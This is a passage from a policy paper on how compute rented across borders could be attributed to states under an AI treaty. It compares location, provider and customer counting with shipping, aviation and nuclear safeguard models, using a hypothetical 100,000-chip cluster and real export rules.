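| Customer's state | The company's offices and staff at home | What happens at the site | The company, through penalties at home |

### What a provider's records show

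The idea that cloud providers could oversee rented compute comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and refuse some business under anti-money-laundering rules. In its scheme, providers would protect the systems on their machines, keep records, check what customers tell them and cut off customers who break the rules.

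The evidence here on what providers can see comes from privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. A customer can give a false name, address or location, but it can hardly alter the billing record of which machines it rented and for how many hours. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines for maintenance, and a customer could disguise those patterns only by slowing its own work. Some providers record how busy each chip is. They generally do not inspect code or data, and they design their services so that they can't.

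The billing record alone is enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the rental time. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. For example, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single calculations such as additions), and they estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to do that many. A customer that rented 16 H100s for a month therefore can't have broken the limit, and nobody needs to inspect its work to establish that.

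The provider can learn much less about a large customer from the same record. If C's 40,000 chips were H100s, it would have 2,500 times as many, and could reach the limit in about seven hours if they worked together without losses. C rents them for six months, so the provider would have to examine how the chips were used to find out whether C trained a large model.

Training is recognisable because the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet. Researchers trained software to recognise such patterns using records of over 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and it identified which of ten kinds of model a job involved with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would do as well in real data centers, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high if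 each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

They suggest combining the software with declarations. A customer that wants a large cluster would identify itself and declare its planned use. The provider would compare the declaration with the patterns of use it sees, and its staff would investigate any mismatch. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, as money launderers divide cash into small deposits, so the providers would need common reporting rules to see all of it.

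It is harder to see how customers use bare-metal rentals, because the provider may have only the billing, power and network records. It might infer from these that a customer is training a large model, but not what the model is for.

### Whose name is on the account

The customer's identity is the weakest record for attribution. The Chinese developer in Malaysia rented through a Singaporean company and then a Malaysian one, so the data center's accounts would have shown a local customer. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers trace who ultimately owns or controls a customer, as banks do for risky clients. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so the extra work would be manageable.

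It would have done little good in the Malaysian case because the data center itself had asked the developer to register a local company. A provider earns money from its customers, so it has little reason to look for grounds to refuse them. Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to make spot checks on providers and to consider a register of chip sales. They are most concerned about a provider that is also an AI developer or works closely with one, since both companies gain from hiding a violation. In the 100,000-chip cluster, the provider uses 70% of the chip-years itself, and no independent company records what it does with them.

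Their main example was an American executive order of October 2023, which told the government to make U.S. providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea, because operators abroad must know where a customer has its headquarters to determine whether they need authorization.

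### Which government should receive the records

Providers with data centers in many countries can face conflicting laws. The United States passed a law in 2018 to obtain data that American providers stored abroad, while European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Customers also have reason to worry about who will read the reports. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked, and Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the U.S. government used its surveillance powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

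Under the proposal for close allies, the provider would report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with the United States. If a French company rented from an American provider, France would receive the report. The customer's state would then be the overseer, even though it has no access to the site. This works between governments that trust each other, but the report would be useless if state C's government had encouraged the forbidden training.

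Confidential computing would also protect customers, because the hardware keeps their data encrypted even while the chip works on it. The provider can't read the data, so no government can force the provider to reveal it. With further development, customers might also use this hardware to prove particular facts, such as what kind of data they trained on, without revealing the data. Until then, wider use of confidential computing would leave providers with less to report.

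Scher and colleagues, writing a year later, designed checks that rivals could use without relying on the provider's word. The operator would declare its workloads, and an international body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the site continuously. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors would check the provider too, whereas under the 2024 proposal the provider does much of the checking.

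Continuous inspection is expensive and intrusive, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to monitor chips remotely. However, they think chip owners could bypass today's monitoring technology. They cite an estimate that developing secure enough features would take two to five years, and they had seen no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate was published. If they are right, a treaty signed soon would need the cooperation of the state hosting the chips, whichever state the treaty counted them against.

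### Three ways of counting, and who supports them

The argument for attributing compute by location is that states can enforce rules on their own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that this approach could help countries without leading AI companies or a large market, since they could still set conditions for the data centers on their soil. But their survey shows that outsiders know little about those data centers. In October 2023 they found 187 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centers, belonging to six large providers, and 101 of these offered AI chips. Nobody they interviewed would say how many chips a region had, because providers treat the numbers as highly confidential.

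The number of cloud regions is a poor measure of a country's AI compute. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States 22, but eight of the American regions offered the H100 and none of the Chinese ones did. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, while Richardson and colleagues used an estimate of 54%. Both could be right, since they may cover different dates and kinds of chip, but a treaty would need declarations that inspectors could check.

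Judging by location can also overstate a government's control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), an engineering paper, says in its review of earlier studies that control depends on the hardware's owner and origin as well as its location.

Counting by provider attributes compute to the company that supplies it. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centers, because those entities hold the accounts and can refuse service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count this way when they report that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Many of Google's chips are also in the 75% that the United States hosts, so the two figures overlap and can't meaningfully be added. Counting by provider appeals to the United States because American companies run so many foreign data centers. Other host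 countries might see an American count of chips on their territory as a claim to control those chips.

American regulators now consider the customer when deciding who may use exported chips in foreign data centers. Counting compute by customer would suit a treaty aimed at the companies that end up with the models, but it would depend on the records that are easiest to falsify.

### What treaty proposals do about foreign customers

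The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues attributes compute mainly by location. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to declare every cluster in its jurisdiction with more computing power than 16 H100s. The party's register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are linked, and would be updated at least every 90 days. That information does not identify the customer. A party would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips, but a rental would seem to need no notice because no chips move.

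The draft can work without customers' names because it limits each training run and sets no national totals for compute. It bans runs above 10^24 operations everywhere and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, so the limits are the same whether the chips count against H, P or C. It still matters who has to stop a forbidden run. The draft requires each party to prevent violations within its "borders and jurisdictions", which could make H responsible for the site and C responsible for its company. This overlap helps oversight because either state could act if the other did not.

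The draft has a looser rule for companies from countries outside the treaty. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, but under the commentary they could rent chips in a member state, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. The commentary also includes a ban on remote access as a stricter option. Monitoring makes sense if the only aim is to prevent dangerous training, but the researchers also want to use access to chips as an incentive to join the treaty, and a country that can rent them has less reason to join.

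There is also some tension within the draft. Its opening article allows only parties to "own or operate" AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision. A customer of a managed service doesn't operate any chips, but a bare-metal customer arguably does. Unless the drafters settle the question, companies from a country outside the treaty could be free to rent managed services but barred from renting bare metal.

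*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects. The proposal draws on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. National regulators would license and inspect their own companies, and the new organisation would check whether each country's oversight met the common standard. This should worry countries with leading AI companies less than foreign inspections would, because outsiders would see fewer commercial secrets.

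Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own access to the market. Punishing a violator normally requires governments to coordinate, but under this rule it would happen unless they coordinated to avoid it.

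Rented compute makes it unclear which country an AI system comes from. Suppose country H is certified, country C is not, and AI systems from uncertified countries are banned from import. A company from C rents chips in H, trains a model there and sells software that uses it. If a model comes from the country where it was trained, the company avoids the ban by renting abroad. If every country in the supply chain counts, the ban applies because the developer is from C. The broader reading closes the loophole, but an importer would have to learn where every supplier had trained its models and who controlled each supplier.

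*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the aviation and shipping bodies, ICAO and the IMO, for combining common standards, risk-based oversight, accident investigation and audits. Auditing states on AI would also require a rule for which state is responsible for each cluster, as aviation and shipping have through their registers. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each chip. This would help trace sales, but it would not by itself identify customers who rent chips, because they don't own them.

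### The American rule that counted by country and by company

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that attributed compute by both location and provider. Most countries outside a group of close allies had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. Approved providers with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could build beyond those quotas, but had to keep at least 75% of their worldwide AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American providers also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The same chips in the same country could therefore count against its quota or against a foreign provider's 7% limit, depending on who ran them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the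 Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### A Chinese company's chips in Jakarta

A rental that The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 shows how the different rules would work. Aivres, a California server company in which the Chinese manufacturer Inspur has a stake, sold 32 racks with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks in a Jakarta data center for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, to use.

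Indonesia is both the host state and the provider's state, China is the customer's state, and the United States is the supplier state. Counting by location or provider attributes the chips to Indonesia, and only counting by customer attributes them to China. If a treaty traced the provider's owners instead of its place of business, it would bring in two more places, because Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong jointly control Indosat.

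Indonesia would have had difficulty noticing the rental from the outside. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a Texas site with 100,000 similar chips has over 200 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the Jakarta chips would need around 5 megawatts, which would not stand out in a large city. Indosat had the customer's contract and could have reported it, but American rules at the time permitted Jakarta as a destination.

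### When the host accepts another state's law

Some governments have agreed to limit their own powers over a data center. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data center in Luxembourg, so that its government can keep working if an attack or invasion disables its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's rooms without Estonia's consent. People call this a data embassy because the protection resembles that of diplomatic buildings. The agreement covers one government's own data and equipment, which is a much simpler case than a commercial cluster with customers from several countries.

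Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025, would apply the idea to commercial computing. A foreign government could have a hub for its own use. A company could run a hub under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A provider in Saudi Arabia could also host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved. The consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft has no legal force unless the government enacts it.

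These arrangements would complicate a treaty that relied on host states for inspection. If a cluster in Saudi Arabia operated under American law, Saudi inspectors might need American consent to enter it or see the provider's records. The treaty would have to assign inspection to the United States or require both governments to admit international inspectors. The Saudi government would still control the roads and the power supply, so the United States would depend on it to keep the agreement.

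## Which of the three models fits compute rented across borders?

The Saudi draft law would let another state's law govern computing on Saudi soil, much as Article 83 bis lets another state supervise an aircraft. Published work rarely develops such comparisons, and none seems to apply Article 83 bis, ship registration or obligation codes to rented chips. Writers on AI governance usually cite ICAO and the IMO as examples of institutions rather than for their rules on which state is responsible for what. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, groups them with the Financial Action Task Force as bodies that check whether governments adopt good regulations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cautions that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

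*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, comes closer to attribution. It uses three levels of sovereignty over compute from earlier research: territorial jurisdiction, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. These roughly correspond to H, P and S in the example of the 100,000-chip cluster. The list omits the customer's state, although the customer keeps the model when the rental ends.

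The mapping below is therefore an inference from how each system works, except where a source is cited. In the cluster, C's company rents 40,000 chips for the first six months, D's company uses a managed service equivalent to 10,000 chips all year, and S attached conditions to 60,000 chips. The shipping model needs one more state, F, whose register the owner chooses.

### The same cluster under each model

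All figures are in chip-years.

| Rule | F | H | P | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping: the owner registers in F | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Shipping: C's rental moves to C's flag | 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 × ½ = 20,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Aviation: H as state of registry | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Aviation: state of the operator | 0 | 0 | 70,000 + 10,000 = 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
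| Nuclear: location accounts | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Nuclear: S's conditions by proportionality | 0 | 0 | 60% of 70,000 = 42,000 | 60% of 20,000 = 12,000 | 60% of 10,000 = 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Nuclear: S's conditions after exchanges | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

In the shipping rows, the same state gets both the count and the duty to inspect because both follow the flag. Aviation separates the two, so the registry row shows nationality and the operator row shows which state would supervise if H agreed to transfer its duties. The last two rows cover only the 60,000 chip-years over which S has a say, divided by who uses them.

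### Do chips need a flag?

Unlike a ship, the rented chips never leave H's territory. Registering the cluster in F would give another state a claim, but a weak one, because F would need H's help to inspect the machines or shut them down.

A cluster's flag would also be easier to change than its location. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that nobody can move compute without considering power, cooling and connection delays. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, moving the cluster would require some 200 megawatts elsewhere. Changing its registration might take a few days, so open registries could compete for clusters as they do for ships.

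The bareboat version describes the use of the chips better, but C would have to inspect a building in H. It also does not help D, because D's company never has particular machines that could change flag.

Choosing a flag would not free the provider from S's conditions either. In the blog post *The Global Compute Cartel*, karimalmansour considers whether chip companies could escape American rules by moving their designs to an entity in Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Zurich. He compares this to treaty shopping, in which investors set up a company in a country with a favourable investment treaty, but concludes that the comparison fails because export controls define jurisdiction differently. This is one commentator's view and it concerns chip designs, but the American rule of November 2026 applies to exported chips in data centers worldwide.

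Port state control is the useful part of the shipping system because it relies on physical access. Port states are only a second check on ships, whereas H would be the main inspector of a data center.

### Is a bare-metal rental a dry lease?

In aviation, the state of the operator depends on who has operational control. C's company decides which programs to start and when to stop them, so it resembles an airline with a dry-leased aircraft. D's company submits jobs and the provider decides where they run, which resembles a wet lease. This model therefore attributes 20,000 chip-years to C and 80,000 to P, including the 10,000 that P supplies to D.

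The line between the two is less clear for managed services than for aircraft. Heim and colleagues count a service as compute provision if customers have enough freedom in how they use the hardware, and exclude services that only give access to a ready-made model. By that test, D's company would look more like an operator if it trained its own model through the managed service. D would then be responsible for 10,000 chip-years and P for 70,000, the same split as when compute is counted by customer.

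A bigger weakness of the dry-lease comparison is that a provider can cut off a customer's machines at any moment, while a leasing company cannot stop the engines of an aircraft it has delivered. The provider also handles the building, the power supply and the repairs, most of which would be the airline's responsibility under a dry lease. C's company therefore controls the work only as long as the provider keeps the machines running.

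In aviation, the state of the operator is also better prepared for a transfer of duties, because it certifies the airline and already has inspectors and files on it. AI developers generally need no such permit to rent chips, so a transfer could give C's government a duty that it has no office to carry out.

Without an agreement under Article 83 bis, H would keep responsibility for all 100,000 chips, whatever the terms of the rental contract. With such an agreement, C would take on some duties, but H's total would still be 100,000 chips.

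### Governments that already share authority over a data center

The closest real arrangements to such a transfer are data embassies (also called digital embassies), like Estonia's in Luxembourg. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), prepared with the consultancy Bain & Company, describes several. In 2021, Monaco followed Estonia in making an agreement with Luxembourg. A Bahraini law lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud services, subject to case-by-case approval.

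The nearest match is the virtual hub in Saudi Arabia's draft law, where a provider hosts customers' data under a foreign state's law. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* explains that the customer's state would also supervise the content, investigate and enforce. If H were Saudi Arabia, C's authorities could in principle supervise what their company kept on the 40,000 chips. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, a hub can be an isolated, clearly marked part of a data center, which would suit a customer with its own racks.

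Digital embassies protect a customer's data from the host, whereas a compute treaty needs to allow inspection. The World Economic Forum does suggest that host and guest could set up a joint commission to regularly review monitoring data and audit results. Such a commission could serve a treaty if its members also had the right to enter the site.

The Saudi arrangement could also end quickly. The government could revoke an approval to protect national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute. The transition period, which is 120 days for virtual hubs, for example, might give C's company time to remove its data and models. But the provider's chips would still be in Saudi Arabia, and their owner would have no more leverage than the leasing companies had over aircraft parked in Russia.

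### Can a chip carry an obligation?

S's conditions apply to 60% of the chips. Under the proportionality principle, they would cover 60% of each party's use, or 12,000 chip-years for C, 6,000 for D and 42,000 for the provider.

Exchanges could change this result without moving any chips. The 40,000 chips without conditions supply 40,000 chip-years in a year, and C and D together use only 30,000. If accounts are kept yearly, the provider could therefore record both rentals as free of S's conditions and assign all 60,000 obligated chip-years to itself.

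The same accounts fail if they have to balance every day. From January to June, C and D together use 50,000 chips, but only 40,000 chips have no conditions, so at least 10,000 of the rented chips would be subject to S's conditions for six months, or 5,000 chip-years. The provider would have what American nuclear auditors call a negative balance, which would disappear from the annual figures once C's rental ended. A treaty that adopted exchanges would therefore have to specify how often the accounts must balance.

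Proportionality may be unnecessary for chips. Unlike uranium atoms, chips have serial numbers, and a provider can list the racks that a bare-metal customer occupies. S could check whether any chips in those racks were among its 60,000.

In this example, however, exact tracking would give S less control than proportionality, because the provider could serve C's company entirely from the other 40,000 chips. Under proportionality, S's conditions would apply to 60% of any rental, whichever racks C's company used.

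The American rule is stricter than either method. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it covers American items built into or mixed with foreign-made ones, with no exception for small shares. The rule applies above computing power equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If C's company were Chinese and only 2% of its 40,000 chips were American H100s, the rental would include 800 H100s, so the provider would need a licence.

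Compute use is also much harder to check afterwards than uranium. Inspectors can weigh a tank of uranium in July and compare the result with the plant's records since March. Counting chips in July shows that the chips exist, but not who used them in March. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing makes a record of use cheap to produce. But an inspector would have to compare that record with others, many of which the same company wrote.

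The conditions would not need to last as long as nuclear ones. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on superintelligent AI, puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. Most of what S controls would become obsolete within that time, although models trained on the chips could remain in use.

### Should conditions pass to the trained model?

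Nuclear obligations can pass from uranium to the plutonium a reactor makes from it. American policy on the equivalent question for AI has changed within two years. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, the Biden administration's 2025 framework would have required licences for closed model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and closed weights are those the developer does not publish. If C's chips were H100s running without losses, they would reach that figure in about a month.

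Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on model weights. But Jones Day notes that a provider needs a licence when customers use remote access to train or supply models for companies from China and the other restricted countries. The United States therefore now controls the rental of compute to produce such models rather than the finished weights. If a company from D, an American ally, trained a model for a Chinese client, the company's own nationality would not settle whether the provider needed a licence.

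Obligations would also be harder to divide for models than for plutonium. An operator can split plutonium between suppliers by weight, but conditions can't sensibly cover only 60% of a model. They would have to cover the whole model and every copy, including copies that never ran on S's chips, so even a small share of obligated compute could give S a claim over all later use.

### Which model suits counting?

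The location accounts that nuclear inspectors use are the easiest to verify, because chips change place far less often than they change users and an inspector can count them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* proposes gathering chips in declared facilities. It says verification should be straightforward at large data centers because intelligence agencies probably know where those data centers are. Host governments are also starting to require some of this information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

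However, counting by location would attribute to H 100,000 chip-years that its companies never used. The aviation operator rule comes closer to counting by customer, but it leaves D's work in P's total.

Counting compute by flag state works worst, because the owner chooses which state the compute is attributed to. Supplier states' conditions, as in the nuclear model, don't work for totals either. Several suppliers could place conditions on the same chips, as they do with uranium, so the chips would be counted more than once.

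Managed services are the hardest case for a customer count, because one customer's jobs may run in several countries. Providers can already reduce the problem by letting customers confine inference (running a trained model) to particular regions. *Beyond Training* describes products from Amazon, Google and Anthropic that do this, and rates the method as ready to use. A treaty could require D's company to choose H as its region, so that the customer record and the location record referred to the same chips. The provider would then have less freedom to use idle machines elsewhere.

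### Which model suits oversight?

Of the three models, aviation divides duties most exactly. An agreement between two governments can specify which of them supervises which task, for which machines and until what date, and third countries can read it. But negotiating each agreement is slow, while a large cloud provider signs up new customers constantly.

An agreement between governments could still work for the biggest rentals. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Two governments could negotiate an agreement within the first months of such a contract. C's six-month rental would probably end before they finished, and a managed-service job would end before they started.

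H would still have to inspect the site, but some of the relevant information is elsewhere. C's government can demand the developer's plans and examine a model that the company has brought back to C. A sensible transfer would therefore move supervision of the developer to C and leave supervision of the building with H.

This division is weak if C's government wants the forbidden training to succeed, because H's inspectors would then be the only outside check. Under bare-metal rental, they might see little more than power use and network traffic.

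### Which model suits consent?

Nuclear obligations fit best because suppliers designed them to keep conditions attached after a sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how countries accumulate and use compute over time. Nuclear cooperation agreements have worked on that principle for decades.

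The American rule attributes compute in several ways at once. The licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil depends on the host state. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying transactions with companies that are headquartered in the United States or have a parent headquartered there, which is attribution by company. The limit on renting to Chinese companies depends on the customer. If H were Malaysia, the same chips could need no licence when an American company ran them, one licence when a Malaysian company did, and another when either served a large Chinese customer.

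The rule lacks the other government's agreement, which nuclear suppliers get by treaty. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggests making chip trackers a formal part of rules between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which would be closer to the nuclear arrangement. Many chips could be involved, since a preliminary agreement covers about 500,000 a year.

There is also likely to be disagreement about whether past rentals were legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary on the rule, reports that BIS considers renting such chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In May 2026, however, Tan had described these rentals as perfectly legal. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because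 it thought it needed new powers. A Malaysian or Indonesian provider could reasonably complain that nobody told it about the ban.

Supplier conditions also apply only to exports. Tan points out that chips sold to companies operating inside the United States are not exports, so BIS has few tools to stop those companies renting them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's account of the November rule describes controls on foreign data centers, which suggests that the gap remains. The nuclear system has a similar limit, because a supplier owes itself no obligations on its own uranium. S could therefore prohibit C's company from using its chips in H while a provider in S rented that company the same model of chip.

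Strict conditions may also reduce the amount of compute they cover. Tan reports the argument that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, though China currently has few to export. If the provider in H replaced 20,000 of S's chips with others, S's share of the cluster would fall from 60% to 40%, and C's obligated use would fall from 12,000 chip-years to 8,000.

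### A scheme that combines the three

No single model serves all three purposes, but a scheme could combine parts of them. It could keep a location ledger, tag each rental with its customer, use transfer agreements for long contracts, and have the host carry out inspections. S's conditions would be recorded separately, against serial numbers.

H would declare every chip on its territory, and inspectors would count the chips to check the declaration. The provider would then record who was using them. For outside customers, the tag would show where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, the number of chips, and when the rental starts and ends.

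| Record | January–June | July–December | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located in H | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Used by the provider from P | 50,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Used by the company from C | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Used by the company from D | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips under S's conditions | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The three lines for users must add up to the number of chips in H on every date, just as the amounts under a nuclear plant's obligation codes must add up to its physical stock. A treaty that capped compute by customer would take its totals from those lines and check their sum against the location line. It would leave S's line out of every total because that line overlaps with the others.

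Suppose C's company signs its contract in December. The provider enters the rental in an international register, and C's government confirms that the company is one of its own, just as both aviation authorities confirm an entry at ICAO. If any of the 40,000 chips are S's, S must consent before the rental starts. The chips begin to count against C on 1 January, and the tag expires automatically on 30 June, as Britain's registration of a chartered ship does. If the rental lasted five years, H and C could agree that C would supervise the developer.

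The scheme needs a rule for compute whose tag nobody confirms. Counting this compute against H would mean that states could not all declare zero, and it would give the host a reason to identify customers. For example, the compute that the Chinese developer rented through a Malaysian company would use up part of Malaysia's allowance until someone showed that the developer was Chinese.

### Where the combined scheme would fail

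The scheme's main weakness is the provider's entry for its own use. If the provider recorded C's rental as its own work, the table would show 90,000 chips for P, 10,000 for D and none for C in the first half of the year. The total would still match a physical count of 100,000. Catching this would require the kind of monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

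According to Tan, customers could also hide behind shell companies, disguise their location with private networks, or split training across several clusters. The American rule is meant to address some of these methods. According to National Law Review, it covers access through intermediaries, adds up capacity across data centers that share work, and treats a data center's refusal to provide enough information about its customers as a warning sign for exporters. These checks still depend on private companies investigating their own customers. Tan notes that American auditors already consider BIS stretched by its work on hardware exports.

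Tagging only rentals above a threshold would create another gap. Tagging every small rental would be unmanageable, but a treaty that copied the American limit would leave a lot of compute untagged. In about 16 days, a customer with 750 H100s could reach the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. A customer who wanted 40,000 could rent them in 54 lots of 750 or fewer from providers that don't share records. Connecting those lots for a single training run would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model on them would be easy.

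The rule for unconfirmed tags works only if H is short of allowance. A host with few AI companies of its own might not mind having foreign customers' compute counted against its allowance, and could sell what it doesn't use by not checking who is behind local companies. That would bring back the open registry, except that the state would have to host the chips. A treaty could reduce the temptation by giving H a small allowance or auditing its checks, but H would probably resist both.

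If H stayed outside the treaty, the location ledger would not exist. P could make its company report the customers, so the 20,000 chip-years of C and the 10,000 of D would still appear, but nobody could inspect the site. A provider could also move its headquarters to a state outside the treaty. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits in common rules for compute providers, and its criteria for deciding what needs international rules include this kind of shopping for lax regulation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also finds most circumvention in the gaps between national systems.

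A quarrel between H and the other states would be worse, because the scheme relies on H for the ledger, the inspections and physical access. H could seize the chips, as Russia kept the aircraft, and stop reporting. The register would still show who had owned them, which would help the owners claim compensation. But C and P could not shut down machines in H unless the hardware allowed remote control, and S's right of consent would have little effect.

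States might also disagree about the tag itself. In 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms. Tan reports that China responded to this, and to American tariffs, with sweeping limits on rare earth exports before the two sides agreed to a one-year truce. A tag that traced a customer to its ultimate parent would use a similar ownership test. China might accept it in a treaty that applied the same test to American companies, but it would have little reason to confirm tags that the United States could then use to deny Chinese companies S's chips. To get C's cooperation, a treaty might have to stop S from using the register to enforce its own export rules, and S would then lose its best source of information.
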